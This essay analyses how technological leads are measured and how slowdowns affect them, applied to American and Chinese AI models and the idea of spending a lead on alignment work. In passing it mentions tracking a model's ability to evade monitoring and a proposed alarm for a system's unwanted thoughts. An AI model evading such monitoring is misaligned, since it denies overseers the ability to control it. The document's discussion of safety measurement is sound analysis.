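# How Long a Technological Lead Lasts When Progress Slows or Speeds Up

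## What a technological lead is and what it is wanted for

A technological lead is the advantage that one firm or country holds over another in what its technology can do. Business scholars have long studied how companies win and lose such leads. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also study them, because some hope that a careful AI developer could get ahead of its rivals and use the extra time to make its systems safe. How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast the whole field is moving, but people disagree about whether leaders tend to lose their lead or keep it when innovation slows. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the lead in different ways.

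Suppose two firms make machines whose performance can be measured by a single test. The *leader*, the firm with the best performance so far, has 100 points. The *follower*, the firm behind it, has 95. Both gain 10 points a year. The *frontier* is the best performance anyone has reached at a given date, here the leader's 100 points. The *pace* is how much the frontier rises in a month or a year, here 10 points a year.

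This lead can be stated in three ways. The *performance gap* is the difference in performance on one date, here 5 points. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level of 95 points, here six months. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. At 10 points a year, closing the 5-point gap would also take six months. While the pace holds steady, the two times are equal and it doesn't matter which one is used.

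If both firms slow to 5 points a year on the same day, the performance gap stays at 5 points, but the catch-up time doubles at once to a year, because the follower must cover the same distance at half the speed. The calendar lag rises gradually, to nine months after half a year and twelve months after a full year, because it is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.

If the leader alone slows to 5 points a year, the follower draws level after a year. After six months, the gap is down to 2.5 points and the catch-up time to three months. But the calendar lag is still six months and doesn't yet reflect the follower's gains, because the follower has only just reached the 100 points at which the leader slowed.

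| Half a year after the change | Performance gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm slows | 5 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both halve their pace | 5 points | 9 months | 12 months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 2.5 points | 6 months | 3 months |

So the lead has doubled, grown by half, stayed the same or shrunk by half, depending on what "the lead" means.

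### What slows progress, and what carries it across

In a *field-wide slowdown*, progress becomes harder for everyone, so the leader and the follower both slow, as when every chipmaker reaches the same physical limits. In a *leader-only slowdown*, the leader slows or pauses while the follower continues at its own speed. For example, one AI company might stop training new models for three months to test the ones it has, while its rivals keep training.

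*Diffusion* is progress that the follower makes from the leader's ideas, products, people or secrets rather than from its own research. Examples include hiring a rival's engineers and *distillation*, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Diffusion makes catch-up time hard to interpret, because part of the follower's speed depends on the leader. If the leader stops, the follower may soon have less to copy. The 2026 essay *America First* argues that if American AI companies coordinated to slow down, other countries' openly released models would plausibly slow too. Its author admits that this is speculation. If it is right, a slowdown that begins with only the leader becomes partly field-wide.

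A *ceiling* is a level that performance cannot pass, or beyond which improvement no longer matters to users. For example, listeners gain nothing from a wider range in a loudspeaker that already reproduces every pitch humans can hear. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, any follower that keeps improving will reach it too.

### Two intuitions about slow progress

Many people expect slow progress to let followers catch up. On this view, the leader is doing work no one has done before and reaches the limits first, while the follower can still make easier advances.

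The opposite intuition is that slow progress protects leaders, because the faster a technology evolves, the harder it is for any single company to control. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that the durability of a first mover's advantage depends on how fast the technology evolves and how fast customers adopt it. Disruptor League's *Why Being First is not Always an Advantage* (2017) summarizes their argument and cites Hoover in vacuum cleaners and Coca-Cola in soft drinks as firms that kept their position for a very long time in slow-moving businesses. MySpace, Motorola and IBM, which the same article counts as first into social media, mobile phones and personal computers, lead none of those fields today. An article on the business site Zawya also argues that the slow, smooth evolution of the vacuum cleaner industry protected Hoover, whose founder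 produced a first vacuum cleaner in 1908.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because they are a handful of well-known names and concern the order in which firms entered a market, not who has the better technology. Coca-Cola's hold on soft drinks surely owes more to brand and habit than to any lead in performance. The term "first mover" is also loose. Researchers often apply it to several firms in one market and define it differently from study to study, according to *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook chapter. The chapter also reports that rivals seem to imitate and substitute products faster than in an earlier era. *Entry Timing Advantages*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, describes research moving away from the very first entrant and towards "lead time", which is closer to what matters here.

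A debate about AI produced a more exact version of the argument. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological and general superiority large enough for complete world domination, even if AI progress were spread over several years. Kokotajlo later restated the argument, saying that a thirty-year lead was plausibly not enough to dominate the world for most of the human past but plausibly was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. On this argument, if AI brings change 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should also be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

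Kokotajlo (2021) retracted the original argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, saying it had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many unshared ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. A fixed lead in ideas therefore becomes a shorter lead in clock time as innovation speeds up.

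Kokotajlo illustrated this with cars. Two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. This represents projects that each keep their discoveries to themselves and gather speed from their own past work. If 90% of the lead car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. The wind represents discoveries open to all.

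The two intuitions are less opposed than they sound, as the car example shows when the cars brake. If they are travelling at the same speed, three seconds apart, and each brakes on passing the same signpost, the front one slows first, so the distance between them shrinks, but they stay three seconds apart. Likewise, if each of the two firms drops to 5 points a year only on reaching 100 points, the performance gap falls from 5 points to 2.5 and the calendar lag stays at six months. If both cars brake at the same instant, the distance stays the same and the time between them grows, just as the lag grew when both firms slowed on the same day. So people who expect slow progress to help followers are probably thinking of limits at a certain level of performance, and measuring the lead in performance. People who expect it to protect leaders are thinking of a slowdown that starts on a certain date,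 and measuring the lead in time.

The follower does not catch up in either case, and slower progress alone would not change that. For the follower to catch up, progress must reach a ceiling, the leader alone must slow down, or diffusion must be strong enough that the follower advances faster than the leader.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

These distinctions matter in AI because of a strategy called *spending the lead*, in which a careful developer, or the country that hosts it, gets ahead of its rivals and later slows down to do safety work while they are still behind. The safety work is mostly *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.

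Developers want extra time because careful work is slow. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that alignment needs extra code and testing, and rules out doing everything the fastest way. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Yudkowsky compared a responsible project that hurried where it could with one that cut every possible corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar *compute*, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models. He estimated that the responsible project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. This is a considered guess, based on an analogy with other engineering in which failure is expensive, such as space probes and secure operating systems, and nobody has measured it.

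Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a companion piece that July, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which MIRI (2022) later released in a collection on alignment. Soares imagined a team that could, if it were reckless, have its system improving itself without limit within a year, and asked what might force the team to use up its lead by stopping to rebuild. In one example, the team wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks a certain kind of thought, but the system's internal workings are too opaque for the programmers to find those thoughts. In another, the team decides that it cannot safely go on until it has retrained the whole system to be more transparent, which takes months.

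According to a comment on the list, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity would need at least one AGI group that was highly safety-conscious, had enough of a resource advantage to hope for AGI "with more than a year of lead time", and kept its secrets well enough that diffusion would not erase the lead at once. Neither the comment nor the list states that a year would be enough. The comment adds that a developer probably has to spend the preceding years steering towards systems that are easier to align. Soares warned that the real trouble might come earlier and be worse than anything on the list, with a team that can see its system going wrong but has no idea how to fix it.

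The hope that a lead will provide time for safety work has persisted beyond the group that first wrote it down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic case as "Safety progress takes time" and applies it to every stage of development. The 2026 proposals to deliberately run frontier AI development below full speed, known as *pacing the frontier*, rest on the same reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for an extra year or two.

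If a leader uses its lead to slow down without any agreement among rivals, only the leader slows down. The relevant measure is therefore how long the follower would take to catch up. A lead stated as a calendar lag can mislead if the follower's speed has changed.

Governments and companies want leads for other reasons as well. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* suggests that economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade at most the leading countries' economies would dwarf the others. Anthropic, in its account of two scenarios for 2028, wants democracies ahead so that they can shape the rules for AI. These aims compete with safety work, because a country that slows down to make its systems safe gives up some of the lead it wanted for power or prosperity.

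### Ahead in what?

All of this assumes that one can say who is ahead, which the education writer Stefan Bauschard doubts. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to Amodei's claim that democracies can slow their AI development only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines which capabilities the lead covers, how large it is, or how long it lasts.

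A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing, technical education or the everyday use of AI in its institutions, and different countries may lead in each. In Bauschard's example, American models might solve the hardest mathematical problems while Chinese ones run in more factories, schools and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard looks for a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as a system that can attack weapons and infrastructure whose owners can neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

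The objection is a good one. Anthropic, for example, credits democracies with a substantial lead in compute but concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models, so the size of the lead depends on which of the two is measured.

It weakens the claim that a lead in AI brings military dominance more than it weakens the plan to use a lead for safety work. Someone with that plan can at least name the capabilities that matter, which are those that would make a rival's careless system dangerous and those that would help that system build a better successor. Even so, there may be no clear leader across those capabilities. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader suggested that each capability has its own easy discoveries, so it improves quickly and then levels off, and that rivals will pull ahead in different capabilities.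 Kokotajlo thought that so many uneven advances might average out into a fairly even contest overall, but added that they might not.

Citing a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard also warns that if Chinese leaders came to believe American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Alarm among rivals can therefore shorten a large lead.

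Judging a lead therefore starts with measuring both the lead, on a stated capability and in stated units, and the pace of progress. The next step is to calculate how a change of pace affects the lead. That calculation has to separate slowdowns across the whole field from slowdowns of the leader alone, and allow for leaders and followers raising or cutting their effort as the gap changes. Semiconductors, aircraft and rockets, and software have records long enough to check the result against. AI needs one more adjustment, because it has begun to speed up its own development. The last step is to estimate how many months of safety work a developer or a country can gain by staying ahead.

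## How to measure a lead and the pace of progress

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI in 2026 use different units, and often compare different models. Stanford University's yearly survey of the field gave 2.7% in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence gave 6% in June and about 3% in October. Western experts estimated around six months in September, and Tom's Hardware up to nine months in November. The quickest way to see what such a figure can mean is to calculate one from the scores.

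### From scores to months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. As of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI lists well over a hundred models by score and release date.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, more than any earlier Chinese model on the list. The frontier that day was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, so the performance gap was 5.2 points.

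The calendar lag starts on the date the frontier first reached 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex fell just short in February, with 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score on 5 March, with 158.6. The lag from 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, or 4.4 months.

The pace is the slope of a line through the models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. If the pace is steady, the gap should be roughly the lag times the pace. Here a lag of 4.4 months gives 5.1 points, almost exactly the measured gap.

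This method doesn't always work so well. Each of the five models below was the best from China when it came out. The last column converts the gap into months at 14 points a year.

| Chinese model | Release | Performance gap | Calendar lag | Gap converted at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 points | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 points | 6.7 months | 3.6 months |
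| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 points | 5.7 months | 5.9 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 points | 5.2 months | 7.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 points | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

The two columns of months disagree because the frontier rises in steps. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 raised it by six points in a day. DeepSeek-R1 arrived five weeks later with a score a little below o1's, so its lag looks very short. Kimi K2 Thinking came after the frontier had gained only three points in nearly seven months, so a small gap in score corresponded to a long lag. Over the five models the differences nearly cancel out, and the averages are 4.6 and 4.7 months. A lag measured from a single release can easily be off by two or three months.

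The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American frontier reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in late April 2026, which puts the lag between 2.8 and 7.1 months. This range doesn't account for error in the American scores.

The date of measurement matters as much. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, at a level the American frontier had passed seven months earlier. China's lag fell from 7.1 months that day to 4.4 months on 16 July, although Chinese developers had not become more capable overnight. By 1 September, with no stronger Chinese model on the list, the lag had risen to 5.9 months. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a stronger model, then drops. An estimate is of little use if it has no date or was made in the week of a big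 release.

A release by the leader, by contrast, immediately widens the performance gap but doesn't change the calendar lag, because the date when the leader passed the follower's level stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. For a rival still at Kimi K3's level, the frontier's rise from 162 to 174 would have widened the gap from 5 points to 17, while the lag would have grown only by the months that went by.

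### Why a percentage can shrink by itself

The 2.7% figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which also concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". The report used ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

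But the zero of a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena had set every rating 1,000 points lower, the same votes would have given a gap of 8.4% (39 points on 464). If it had set them 1,000 points higher, the gap would be 1.6%. The 39-point difference is still meaningful, because by the standard chess formula it implies that the American model wins about 56 of every 100 contests against the Chinese one.

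On such a scale, the percentage gap also shrinks as everyone improves, even if the lead in time stays the same. If a follower is always six months and 40 points behind, the gap is 4% when the two models have 1,040 and 1,000 points, and 2.7% when they have 1,540 and 1,500.

Ceilings have a similar effect, and they also distort the gap in points. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was once the standard benchmark for language models. The newsletter Understanding AI gives OpenAI's scores as 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. It puts the practical limit near 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A rival that matched each of these models one release later would always be about a year behind, but it would trail by 2.3 percentage points in 2024 and 1.5 in 2025. A chart of the scores would show the rival closing in until both were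 stuck near 93%.

When the ceiling is known, we can correct for this by measuring how far each score falls below it. OpenAI's scores were 6.6, then 4.3, then 2.8 points below the 93% ceiling, so each new model removed about a third of the remaining gap. On that scale, the pace is steady and the rival's position does not change.

Stanford's data probably have a similar problem. In the same month, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was 10 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, at a level the best American models had passed seven months before. The comparison isn't perfect, because Epoch AI's list doesn't include Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, but a seven-month lag is very different from a gap that has "effectively closed". People who vote on everyday questions may no longer notice which model is stronger, which would limit the differences their votes can show. Stanford HAI also reports a study arguing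 that companies can tune models to do well on Arena without making them more capable in general. Arena is the wrong scale for anyone worried about what a rival's system could do.

The same caution applies to Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. A fall in the gap from 6% to about 3% between June and October would mean that the lead in time had halved only if scores were not close to the scale's maximum and the pace of progress had stayed the same.

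### Which models, and on which tests

Many of the estimates in months compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer. These are easily mistaken for comparisons between countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026, from the test scores of the firm Artificial Analysis, that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them, so America trailed China in open-weight models even though it led overall.

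Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for open-weight models, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, were three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and about seven in September on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos. The May estimate is inconsistent with the pace of progress. Epoch AI gave the average gap as four months or 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. It also compared 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. Faster progress explains some of the mismatch, since the frontier rose at about 18 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026. But even at that pace 8 points takes more than five months, so four months is best read as the low end.

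Gaps in points also can't be compared across editions of the index, because Epoch AI has evidently re-estimated the scale. In its earlier estimate, Epoch AI described a gap of 7 points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are 2.9 points apart on the September 2026 list.

Cybersecurity has the most careful measurements, because governments and companies worry about who can use AI to break into computers. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. The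 top open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These two results come from different tests and different models, so the lead may not have shrunk and then grown as it appears to have. On Epoch AI's general index, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind at release and DeepSeek V4-Pro was 8.5 months behind, so both models lagged further in general ability than in AISI's hacking tests.

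Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. "Similarly strong" is less precise than an equal score, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

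| Estimate | When | What it compares | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI: 2.7% | March 2026 | Best American and best Chinese model | Votes on Arena |
| Epoch AI: 4 months | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | General index |
| AISI: 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | Two open-weight models and earlier closed ones | Cyber tests |
| Fasano and colleagues: 5 months | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview | Building attacks |
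| Barry: 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | Cyber index |
| Raschka: 3 months, and 6 for the best American one | December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | Artificial Analysis scores |

Three errors can shift any of these by months, besides the accidents of release dates.

Developers sometimes train their models, by accident or on purpose, on the questions later used to test them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests, including 8 private ones that no developer could have trained on. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Training on test questions may not explain the whole difference, because the private tests may also cover harder skills. Still, relying on public tests alone is likely to make the follower look closer than it is.

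All of these estimates compare released products, but the leading companies have stronger models in house, which are harder to account for. Even outsiders with access can't tell the public much. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If leaders hold back their best work for longer than followers do, the true lead is larger than the public one. They probably do, since followers often win attention by publishing their models' weights, but outsiders can't measure the difference.

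The remaining error is to treat a country's lead as a company's. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, China was 4.4 months behind America. Even so, Kimi K3 scored higher than the best models that Google, Meta and xAI had released, although its margin over Google's was within the range of error. Claude Fable 5, the leading model, was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's best, a gap of less than a month of progress. An American company that slowed down by four months out of caution, counting on the lead over China, would very likely be overtaken by another American company first.

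### How fast the frontier moves

A lead in months is the capability gap divided by the pace of progress, so an error in the pace causes an error in the lead. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since. The change came with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

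A slope for the whole frontier can hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) split the index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI led the field at the time, the frontier's pace doubled too. Anthropic's pace showed no change that year, then roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. On this reading, the same technique sped up each company once, at different times, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice. Among followers, the Chinese record rose by about 12 points a year from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, a little slower than the frontier.

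The most striking figure for the pace of progress comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures only the first of the two main stages of building a language model. In that stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. In the second, *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. If that probability is 50%, the loss for the word is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of one half. If it is 80%, the loss is 0.22. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

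In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 and measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the average probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

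The sevenfold figure compares a period of fast progress in pretraining with an earlier one in which loss barely moved and models improved greatly, mostly through reinforcement learning. It therefore does not show that AI is progressing seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss. On Epoch AI's index they are 27 points apart.

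General capability has sped up much less, if at all. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 points were about 6 above Epoch AI's trend line for earlier reasoning models, or some five months ahead of it. On 5 December METR published a note on why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend when Epoch AI's index and the MCI, another index, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Loss tests one prediction at a time, whereas most tests of ability let the model write at length first.

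Another, more mundane explanation for the jump comes from gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming to know it is true. If it is right, the steep line shows one company making up for its own delay, and it should flatten. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the opposite, and thinks AI could help bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

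OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The figure is still good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, but it is weak evidence about the frontier as a whole, and it doesn't cover Chinese companies.

Even so, the choice of slope matters a great deal when converting a gap into time. A rival whose loss was 0.022 worse than OpenAI's was a year behind at the old pace, but would be about seven weeks behind at the new pace.

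Pachocki published the data to propose that companies agree on limits, defined partly by loss, and hold off crossing each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and some objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. In the table of Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

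Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains or tests a model, and that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make a model stronger. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels, and for now they can't use loss to tell who is ahead. Anthropic would rather track several things together: overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two may be the hardest to measure, since METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

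## How to calculate what a slowdown does to a lead

The effect of a slowdown on a lead depends on the size of the lead, the pace of progress, and where the follower's progress comes from. The follower slows with the leader if it copies everything, but not if it relies on its own laboratories.

In each calculation, the leader starts with 100 points and the follower with 94, and both gain 1 point a month. The performance gap is therefore 6 points and the calendar lag is six months, which is roughly how far apart Chinese and American AI were on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026. Progress then slows to half a point a month, either for both (a field-wide slowdown) or for the leader alone.

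### Copying after a fixed delay

The simplest model assumes that the follower does no research and always has the technology the leader had six months earlier. Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed a rule of this kind in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, after noting that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their version, the delay shortens as the people choosing the techniques become better educated.

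When the leader slows, this follower keeps gaining a point a month for another six months, because it is still copying the progress the leader made at full speed. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3 over that time and then stays there. The lag and the catch-up time both remain six months throughout. A field-wide slowdown has the same effect as a leader-only one, because the follower has no research of its own to slow down. For the same reason, it can catch up with a leader that stops but can never pass it.

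Nelson and Phelps found the rule unsatisfactory because the delay stays the same no matter how much a follower could gain by copying. They expected a follower with more to gain to copy sooner, and their second model allows for that.

### Own research at equal speed

If the follower has its own laboratories and learns nothing from the leader, the results are the same as for the two machine makers with 100 and 95 points. A field-wide slowdown doesn't change the gap, but it eventually doubles both the lag and the catch-up time. If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up after a year and then moves ahead.

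Under this rule, a lead holds steady only if the two firms have the same speed. A follower that was 20% slower would keep falling further behind, and one that was 20% faster would catch up in two and a half years. Yet Chinese companies have stayed within several months of American ones despite having much less compute. They may use their compute better, but diffusion would also explain why they have stayed close, because a follower that learns from the leader speeds up as it falls behind.

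### Own research plus diffusion

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the follower's progress as a + δG points a month, where a is what its own research adds, G is the performance gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader (diffusion). If δ is 0.1, diffusion adds 0.6 points a month when the gap is 6 points and 0.3 when the gap is 3.

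Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks by a + δG a month, quickly at first and more slowly as less remains to copy. To find out when it reaches zero, add the constant a/δ to the gap. The sum, G + a/δ, decays at the constant rate δ, as a radioactive substance does. It starts at G + a/δ on the day of the halt and has fallen to a/δ when the follower draws level. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of the first amount divided by the second, divided by δ:

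catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The fraction δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research on the day of the halt. If diffusion is negligible, the catch-up time equals the calendar lag. The more the follower depended on diffusion from the leader, the more the catch-up time exceeds the lag.

Gan's calculation uses figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group estimated that America led China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

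With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, δ comes out at about 0.13. The follower's own research then adds 0.2 points a month, and diffusion supplies the other 0.8. After a halt, the gap closes like this:

| Months after the halt | Performance gap | Gain from diffusion, per month | Gain from own research, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 0.47 | 0.20 |
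| 6 | 1.9 points | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 points | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers about two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six months to cover the rest. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its calendar lag suggests. The follower would catch up in six months at its old speed, but it could only keep up that speed while it had someone to copy.

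### A leader that slows but does not stop

Let the leader gain ν points a month (ν is the Greek letter nu). The gap now grows by ν and shrinks by a + δG. It stops changing when the two are equal, at what may be called the resting gap:

resting gap = (ν − a)/δ

At full speed, the gap settles at (1 − 0.2)/0.13, or about 6 points, where the example began. After a change of speed, the gap moves halfway to its new resting value in about five months.

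If ν is smaller than a, the resting gap is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader. Gan concludes that a leader keeps its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which here is a fifth of the leader's former speed. A leader that slowed to a tenth of its former speed would lose the lead after about 16 months, compared with 12 months if it stopped completely. It could still win if the race had a finish line and it got there before then.

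Staying above the threshold may not help the leader much. At a quarter of its former speed, the leader would never be overtaken, but it would end up only about a third of a point ahead, a gap that would take about seven weeks to close. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model, Kimi K3, was five points wide, so nobody could tell from the scores who was leading.

Two more results don't appear in Gan's paper but follow from it in a line each. A lag is a gap divided by the pace, so dividing the resting gap by ν gives

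resting lag = (1 − a/ν)/δ

and putting the resting gap into the formula for catch-up time gives

resting catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(ν/a)

The lag and the catch-up time depend on the two speeds only through their ratio. A field-wide slowdown that halves both a and ν does not change that ratio, so the lag settles back at six months and the catch-up time at twelve, while the gap falls from 6 points to 3. If only the leader halves its speed, the ratio changes, and the gap settles at 2.2 points, the lag at about 4.5 months and the catch-up time at about 6.8 months.

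The lag takes more than a year to settle after a field-wide slowdown. The catch-up time immediately jumps from 12 months to 16, because the follower's research has slowed and the gap has not yet narrowed. The lag climbs to about eight months before it comes back down. A leader that measured its lead in the first half-year would wrongly conclude that the slowdown had strengthened its position.

When only the leader slows, the calendar lag at first rises from six months to just over seven, even as the catch-up time falls from twelve months to nine. The follower is gaining the same points that the leader gained at full speed, but it has less and less to copy, so it takes longer than the leader did. The lag begins to fall only after the follower passes 100 points, the level at which the leader slowed.

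The same formulas apply when the leader speeds up. If only the leader doubled its speed, the gap would more than double to 13.5 points, but the lag would grow only to 6.8 months. The lag could never exceed 1/δ, here about seven and a half months, however fast the leader went, because a wider gap gives the follower more to learn from.

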